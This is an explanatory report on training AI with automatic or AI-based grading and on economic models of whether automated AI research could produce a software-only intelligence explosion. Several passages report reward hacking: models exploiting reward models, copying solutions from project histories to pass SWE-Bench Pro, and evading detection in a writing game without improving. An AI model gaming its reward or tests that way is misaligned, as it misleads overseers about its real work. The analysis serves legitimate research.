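In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games. It started with only the rules and played against itself, choosing its moves at random at first.

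AlphaGo Zero used a neural network that took a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, it used the network to explore about 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had favoured and the final result. A better network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

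People designed the network and search and supplied the rules, but they didn't grade the moves. Self-play also kept the task from becoming too easy, because the opponent improved along with the player.

Go suits this method because a computer can play millions of games and always tell who won. Two copies of a model could compete to write the better business plan, but something would still have to pick the winner.

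### Checking the answer

A program can also check answers to many problems that have no opponent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek that later appeared in *Nature*, describes how the company trained a model on such problems. DeepSeek started with a model that had only been pretrained. For a maths question, a program compared the model's final answer with the known answer and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For a programming question, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model could also earn a reward for laying out its answer in the required format. DeepSeek showed the model no examples of human reasoning at this stage.

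The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training program scored each attempt relative to the other 15:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Suppose four attempts at an algebra problem are correct, twelve are wrong, and all of them follow the format. The format reward is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out. The remaining rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.58.

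Training then changes the weights to increase the average of Aᵢ times the ratio of the attempt's new probability to its old one. This makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A cap on the ratio stops one batch from changing the model too much. If the cap is 1.2, making a correct attempt 1.5 times as likely counts for no more than making it 1.2 times as likely. Training also applies a drift penalty, as in RLHF.

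If only one of the 16 attempts is correct, its advantage is about 3.87, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve the problem occasionally. DeepSeek says the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

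The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. It also learned to write longer reasoning and revisit its earlier steps without being trained on examples of this.

Over the whole run, the program graded about 5.3 million attempts. At five minutes each, human graders would have needed about 440,000 hours and cost $49 million at Mercor's average rate.

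People still did a lot of the work behind this result, including writing the pretraining text and many of the questions. The first version's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so for the released version human annotators rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a more natural style. Another model imitated their rewrites, and people checked what it produced. A survey of the field, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as "dispensing with the need for human feedback", which is true of the individual grades but not of the whole project.

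Some technical work didn't fit the method either. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically, although a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. It also made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because the tests took too long to run, which shows that automatic graders, like human ones, can delay training.

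### Models as graders

Where no program can check an answer, another model can grade it. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method for making a chatbot less harmful using a short list of principles written by people. The chatbot answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote each answer using one of the principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, where RLHF would have used human ones. Human evaluators found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human feedback and about as helpful. But Anthropic had still used human comparisons to train it to be helpful.

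DeepSeek also used AI feedback for helpfulness. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times, with the order chosen at random. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments, kept only the pairs with a clear difference and trained a reward model on about 66,000 of them. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training with these rewards could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

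Rubrics make an AI judge's task more specific. Suppose a rubric for a question about a lease gives five points for the notice period, three for the deposit and two for the right to sublet. An answer that covers only the notice period and subletting gets seven out of ten. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies rubrics to fields without automatic checks, and aims to exploit the gap in difficulty between judging an answer and producing one, which can help an AI judge for the same reason it helps a human one.

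Developers often combine several kinds of grader. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open-weight model, describes using rules to check logic, code and instruction-following, and another model to check answers in science and mathematics. For open-ended requests, a reasoning model estimates the chance that each answer is better than a fixed reference answer. For some tasks, a judge model's middle grade often disagreed with experts' preferences, so the developers replaced its grades with pass or fail. They still used experts' preferences as the standard for grading, though the experts didn't have to grade every attempt.

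AI judges can provide more grades and provide them sooner, but the grades may still be poor. A model that can't follow a proof is no better at grading it than a person who can't, although the judge, unlike a person, can improve with each generation of models. If the judge and the model it trains share the same mistakes, nothing in the loop will correct them. Experiments with rubrics by Yang and colleagues showed how this can go wrong, since the training judge's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores had begun to fall.

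Some developers therefore base the reward on human work instead of another model's ratings. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that models optimised for open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. Its method learns a reward for text that resembles expert writing, so nobody has to grade the model's drafts. But such a reward does little to train the model to write better than the experts.

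### Tasks that models write

Cheap grades are of little use if the model runs out of suitable tasks, and paying experts to write more is expensive. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a way to automate this for agents that operate computer programs through their windows and menus. A generator produces an instruction, a starting state, a completed state and a program that checks whether the agent has finished. The checking program R has to satisfy two conditions:

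R(starting state) = 0 and R(completed state) = 1

For example, if the task is to move a meeting from Wednesday to Thursday, the check should fail on the original calendar and pass on the updated one. These conditions rule out a check that always passes or always fails, but not one that tests only the day and passes even if the agent has deleted the guest list. A separate stage therefore stress-tests the checks and repairs those that don't match the instruction.

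DeepSeek used a similar process for programming problems. A model wrote programs that generated possible test cases. DeepSeek discarded any test that a correct solution failed, then selected tests that caught known wrong solutions. This produced many tests with little new human labour, but it relied on solutions that programmers had already submitted to competition websites.

Writing is harder because it has no correct answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) addresses this with a game called SpyRL, in which players produce texts and then vote on each other's identities. Each player's identity is on record, so the program can check the votes without judging the writing. The paper reports better summaries and stories than the starting model and two competing methods produced. But a player can be hard to detect without writing well, so the game may stop helping once players find ways to avoid detection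 that don't improve their writing.

### Does the skill carry over?

If practice on checkable problems made models equally good at everything else, it wouldn't matter that some work is hard to grade. Skills carry over between similar tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small model on automatically checked puzzles improved its results on a related puzzle it hadn't practised, by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra.

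The evidence is weaker for less similar tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning transferred more of their gains to other tasks than fine-tuned models, which often got worse at tasks that didn't involve reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning did less damage than fine-tuning, but that its gains outside mathematics were limited.

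The best controlled comparison is in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). Yin, Fu and colleagues trained copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. Some copies got mathematics problems with an automatic check, and others got open-ended conversation with a reward model trained on human preferences. The table also includes General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects. The chat scores are the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference model's.

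| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 85.4% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Maths with check, then chat with reward model | 83.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 80.3% |

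Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation, but not nearly as good as training directly on conversation did. General-Reasoner used far more checkable questions, but that didn't close the gap. When Yin and colleagues used a different AI judge, all the chat scores fell, but the ranking stayed the same. The pattern also held for a model twice the size.

Training on conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics, even though the reward model was never given the correct answers. Most of that improvement came within the first 1,000 prompts, so both kinds of training may have mainly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If so, these short runs are weak evidence about how far skills would carry over after much longer training.

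DeepSeek's results show a similar pattern in a much larger model. The stage focused on reasoning raised the model's score on the mathematics competition from 59.0% to 74.0%. On the two chat benchmarks, its AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1% to 55.8%, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. The final stage, which added preference-based rewards, raised those chat scores to 87.6% and 92.3%.

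None of these experiments tested strategy over months or years, but researchers have begun to train models directly on some kinds of research judgement. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models had to predict which of two research ideas would get better results. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Before training, one model scored 25.3% and another 30.0%. Fine-tuning improved their predictions, and models that also had reinforcement learning did about 3% better than models fine-tuned directly on the answers.

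This approach uses the results of past research to turn a matter of judgement into a question with a checkable answer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) instead uses feedback from the scientific community to train one model to judge ideas and another to propose them. It reports that the second model's ideas had higher potential impact than those of other models. But potential impact is itself a prediction, and a model trained on past reactions might undervalue an idea that most scientists would initially reject.

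### When the tests are wrong

An automatic grader can reward the wrong thing even when it is fast and consistent. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, is a useful example because several groups have examined its grader. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code. It passes if the tests for that problem now succeed and the older tests still do.

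METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied whether the people who maintain these projects would accept the changes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and three colleagues recruited four maintainers from three projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%.

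Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers graded their changes than when the automatic tests did. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the original problem.

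The models may have been capable of better work. They had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally receive comments and revise the code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. But the maintainers would have sent back some of the code that passed the tests, and training a model only to pass those tests would not have rewarded it for improving that code.

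Tests can also reject good work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of these. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation that the problem description didn't mention. One test required a function with a specific name, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the description left out. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

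OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Human reviewers decided that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was weak tests, which could let incomplete solutions through.

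A test that is too strict rejects good attempts, while one that is too weak can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task as intended. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. If a model did this during training, it would earn rewards for copying and copy more often. Developers would then have to fix the test, and the model might find another gap.

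AI systems can help with the repairs. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, a review by AI agents, with a human making the final decisions, identified 200 broken tasks. A separate review by engineers found 249, so relying on the agents would have meant missing some of the faults.

### Where human grades are still necessary

Even when nobody grades individual attempts, people still choose the tasks, write the principles and check samples of the results. This work doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of attempts. If an automated grader makes mistakes on 1% of attempts, checking 300 random attempts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, whether the model makes 100,000 attempts or 100 million. But the people checking have to be able to recognise mistakes, and they need larger samples to find rarer ones.

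The premise that rewards come from people is therefore wrong for games, for mathematics with known answers or formal proofs, and for programming tasks with good tests. It is also becoming less accurate for routine computer use. Many AI research tasks have measurable results too, although the choice of which results to pursue is harder to check.

The premise is partly right for work that an AI judge can grade with a rubric, such as answering medical or legal questions. People don't have to read every answer, but experts still have to decide what a good answer contains and notice when the judge makes mistakes. The premise is also partly right for writing maintainable code, because the code's quality depends partly on what other programmers will accept.

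In some fields, such as business advice, the reward could come from real-world results instead of a grader. Chan and colleagues suggest that progress in biology may depend more on real-world feedback, which can be slow, noisy or expensive. These fields may not need human grades, but training still has to wait for the results.

The premise is most accurate for literary quality, long-term strategy and questions of value. Readers' opinions are a large part of what makes writing successful. A strategy may take years to succeed or fail, so any earlier reward has to rely on someone's judgement or a model's forecast. On questions of value, an AI judge can apply principles people have written, but people still have to decide which principles they want.

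## Returns to AI research on fixed hardware

A software-only singularity might not happen even if AI research didn't need human grading. Research usually gets harder as a field matures, so automated researchers might use up the easy improvements faster than their numbers grow. To isolate this effect, suppose that AI systems do all of the research, nobody has to grade their work, and they have enough computing power for their experiments.

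### A model of the loop

Economists often use a simple equation to describe how research effort turns into progress. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the software level, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing yields, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make it about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

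(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

If the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress slows unless the staff keeps growing.

Full automation changes this because the same machines can run more AI researchers as software becomes more efficient. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. Some improvements make each researcher more capable instead of cheaper. The equation covers these too if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Substituting kA for E gives

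(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(λ−β)

where c = k^λ. The growth rate now rises with A if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a constant exponential rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress keeps slowing. In this example, r is about 0.63.

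If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, r is about 1.7, and the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. The total never exceeds eight months, so the equation implies infinitely good software by then.

Physical limits would prevent that. Toby Ord also argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, partly because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. Progress can accelerate forever without approaching infinity at a fixed date. If successive doublings took 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the doubling), each would be quicker than the last, but the total time would still grow without limit.

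Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but some papers write the loop as dA/dt = cA^r, where r is the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both exceed 1 when λ > β. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 but the exponent is 1.05.

### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by looking at what human researchers have achieved. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort also grew at a steady rate, the two exponents must balance, and

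r = λ/β = (growth rate of software) / (growth rate of research effort)

Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which the typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. They estimate that the relevant American workforce grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, though they warn against taking this estimate too seriously.

They put more weight on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and measured software by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. In related fields, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

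Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates of r that Ho and Whitfill published in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below 1. The evidence therefore favours an r above 1 but is too weak to rule out a fizzle.

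These estimates also come from a period when computing grew quickly and most measured progress was in training efficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts with the image-recognition figure and adjusts it to fit fully automated research on fixed hardware:

| Adjustment | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | 1.4 |
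| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't design algorithms for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation, assumed here for 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, similar to Eth and Davidson's earlier best guess of 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. The median of the final range is only slightly above 1. The adjustments are much larger than that margin, so a modest change to any of them could mean that progress slows down instead of accelerating.

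### Ten times faster in 17 months

To show how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of how fast software alone improves training efficiency. The second then takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. They round this up to nine doublings, which take

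4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, which would count as a fast takeoff.

The calculation assumes that automated researchers would at first make progress no faster than today's human staff. But Chan and colleagues also estimate that one leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as current ones. If the automated researchers doubled the initial pace, the whole schedule would take half as long.

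A λ of 1.40 is harder to defend. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is below 1, because people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought uses 0.6 for this reason. Historical growth rates can't show which value is right, because a steady trend determines only the ratio of λ to β.

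Suppose r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6. Then β is about 0.43, λ − β is only 0.17, and each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. The tenfold increase in pace now takes about 37 months instead of 17, and software has to become about a million times better instead of about 370 times. A fast takeoff could still follow, but there would be more time to notice it coming and a greater chance that software would reach its limits first.

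Forethought's median assumptions imply even less acceleration. Under these assumptions, human or AI thinking drives half of software progress and computing for experiments drives the other half, so the effective λ is 0.3. With β at 0.25, r is 1.2, but each doubling still takes 97% as long as the last. A tenfold acceleration would need about 66 doublings, and Forethought expects r to fall below 1 long before then.

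Most of the speed in Forethought's forecasts therefore comes from an initial jump when AI systems take over the research. Forethought's median guess is that software would then improve eight times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32 times. This jump doesn't depend on r being above 1. Even if progress never accelerated further, three years of software progress at the 2020–2024 rate would take four and a half months.

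### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the singularity hypothesis, partly on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find as research advances. Chan and colleagues cite work showing this pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, which have all needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

But acceleration is still possible when ideas get harder to find. The model already accounts for this difficulty through β, and r can exceed 1 even when every doubling takes more work than the last. Computer chips are an example. Forethought cites estimates that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson think these figures may be somewhat too high. The figures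 also include spending on equipment, so the returns to labour alone would be lower. Still, chips improved faster than research effort grew, even though chip research got much harder.

The objection is more convincing as a claim about how long acceleration could last. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows. Forethought guesses that this limit lies between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first system that can fully automate AI research. Its rough estimate assumes that training such a system would take 10²⁸ computing operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would then account for about four orders of magnitude. The rest would come from improving on the brain, for example with better data or a learning algorithm that evolution couldn't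 have produced.

Forethought admits that much of this is guesswork, but a fast takeoff needs only part of the range. Forethought estimates that three years of recent AI progress amounts to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Thorstad's argument would rule out a fast takeoff only if diminishing returns became severe before software had advanced that far.

### What the estimates leave out

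The growth rate of research effort is in the denominator of r, so errors in measuring effort distort the estimate. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. If those neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the one in the data, the count overstates the growth of effort and the estimate of r is too low. The estimate is too high if they grew faster.

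Most estimates of software progress track how much computing it takes to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on how much it takes to run one. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research has similar returns by both measures. They also point out that one brilliant researcher may achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case improvements in ability would matter more than the model assumes. But some past gains may have depended on the rapid growth of computing, so r could be lower once hardware is fixed.

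The most important omission for the grading argument is human-made data. Better data counts as a software improvement, but a count of authors leaves out the contractors who write demonstrations and rank answers. When a company hires more contractors and its models improve, software appears to improve without any extra researchers. This makes r look higher than it would be if human labour couldn't keep up with the automated researchers.

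Nobody has a good estimate of how much past progress came from human-made data, and Ho and Whitfill have called for experiments to find out. Such data would need to account for a large share of past software doublings to bring r below 1 and reverse the conclusion. The share would have to exceed about 29% if r is 1.4, or 47% if r is 1.9. Both figures assume that the supply of human data stops growing and that AI systems can't replace any of it. The second assumption is doubtful, because models already write tasks and grade answers.

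Paid grading probably did little to inflate the original estimates, because most of them measure pretraining and people grade answers only after that. Grading matters more for Forethought's adjusted median, because the step from 2.8 to 4 covers improvements made after pretraining. Without that step, the same adjustments end at about 0.8. Removing the whole step would be too pessimistic, since some of those improvements came from better prompting and other methods that need few human grades. But the median stays above 1 only if roughly half of the increase from that step can continue without new human labour.

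### Can a million researchers work at once?

All these estimates come from periods when the number of researchers grew fairly gradually. Full automation could quickly add millions of researchers, and it is unclear whether they would all have useful work to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models are wrong to imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, even though these models assume that each extra researcher adds less than the last.

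Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more quickly. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, probably several times before the factory's productivity rises. No number of engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. A good simulator would let them test many changes in parallel, but someone would have to develop it first.

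He calls such tools parallelization technology. For AI research, they include systems that divide a project among many AI agents and combine their results. If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual model still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve no faster than that technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

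An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model. He says researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. To measure it, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

AI systems doing research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with all the knowledge of existing copies, without years of training, and thousands of copies can share experiment logs. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Individual AI systems could also become smarter, which would speed up research without adding more researchers. However, copies of the same model tend to share the same biases, so a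 thousand copies may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His argument weakens forecasts of when it would happen more than it weakens the case for a large initial speed-up. It also makes the λ of 1.40 in the 17-month example look less plausible, because that value implies researchers become more productive as more of them work at once.

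### What forecasters expect

Forethought ran many simulations with different values for the initial speed-up, r, the effective λ and the distance to the limits of software. It measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and computing:

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
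| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Because Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, three years of total progress means six years of software progress. The forecasts apply only after AI systems have fully automated the research. They assume that computing power stays fixed and that no human bottleneck slows progress, such as a pause to let people understand new developments. A required human grading step would be another bottleneck, so these probabilities don't measure how much grading would matter.

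Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has put the probability that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%. This isn't directly comparable with Forethought's figures, which concern three years of progress happening in one. Progress could accelerate without reaching that pace, and a large initial speed-up could reach it without further acceleration.

Other forecasters disagree with Forethought in both directions. Forethought roughly calculates that Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario in *AI 2027* is faster than about 80% of its own simulations. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in its specific numbers, but odds near even are more reasonable than confidence either way when the outcome is this uncertain.

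Progress could also be rapid for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this might be comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined. That pace wouldn't by itself be a fast takeoff, but the systems improving at that pace could already do all of AI research.

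### How strong is the loop now?

AI systems already help improve their successors, but people still do an important part of the work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI carried out with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the automated 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

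The set of research tasks can grow, because cheap AI labour lets a company try things it would never have paid people to do. But the arithmetic helps explain how AI can do a lot of research without dramatically changing the pace of progress. The newest systems also still find some work difficult. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

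*Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares improving an algorithm to picking apples. An AI agent can collect every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but it can't reach the higher ones. Its first improvements may come quickly, with sharply diminishing returns after that. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work.

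Chan and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete used to double about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Companies were also buying more computing power and hiring more people, so this isn't direct evidence of a self-sustaining loop, which would keep accelerating progress even if those inputs stopped growing.

A research note from METR (2026) summarises *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on this question by two METR researchers and seven other economists. The most uncertain part of their model is how much a more capable AI system speeds up the search for better algorithms. The researchers considered several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, and didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration,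 though they describe their numerical estimates as very loose.

Citing the same paper, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion. The modest effect so far is weak evidence about the effect of further automation. In the illustration above, automating half of the work would at most double the pace, but automating 90% could make it ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, so it depends heavily on whether people still have to judge research results.

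## Experiment compute as a limit on software progress

AI research is largely empirical. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether it works, so she trains one model with it and another without, and compares the two. A million AI researchers could propose a million changes in an afternoon, but if the company's machines can test only a thousand a week, most will go untested.

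Better researchers would get more out of each machine by choosing their experiments more carefully and stopping hopeless ones early. Sceptics of a software-only singularity think this helps only up to a point, after which progress depends on the number of machines. Because good ideas get harder to find, each improvement also needs more experiments than the last. The loop could then slow down even if r is above 1, because that condition assumes that more AI researchers always mean more research effort, and extra researchers might add very little without machines to test their ideas.

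### A ceiling on speed

Economists often describe inputs that can partly replace each other with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

F = [ s K^ρ + (1 − s) L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

F is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, all relative to today's levels. The weight s, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of computing. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution:

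σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. If σ is exactly 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes F = K^s L^(1−s), which has diminishing returns to labour but no ceiling. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and there is a ceiling. To find it, keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. L^ρ then shrinks to zero, which leaves

F_max = s^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, this is 2⁵ = 32 when ρ is −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), and 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7 when ρ is −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71). The pace rises towards the ceiling like this:

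| Research labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The weights matter too. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 6 if s is 0.7 and about 410 if s is 0.3.

Davidson says that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. Epoch AI researchers had used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software-only singularity would fizzle out early.

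A ceiling doesn't rule out a fast takeoff by itself. At 32 times the present pace, three years of software progress would take about five weeks. But the pace can't stay there, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If A starts at 1 and g is today's growth rate, then

(1/A) dA/dt = g F / A^β

F has a ceiling, while A^β keeps growing, so progress must eventually slow down. How soon it slows depends on β. Suppose software now doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months and unlimited AI labour immediately raises F to 32. With β at 0.25, the value in Forethought's median assumptions, a thousandfold improvement would take less than four months. With β at 1, close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, it would take about 17 years. A compute ceiling therefore stops the acceleration in both cases but prevents a fast takeoff only in the second.

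### What AI companies' spending suggests

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and computing that gets its research done. This implies

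log(K/H) = constant + σ log(w/p)

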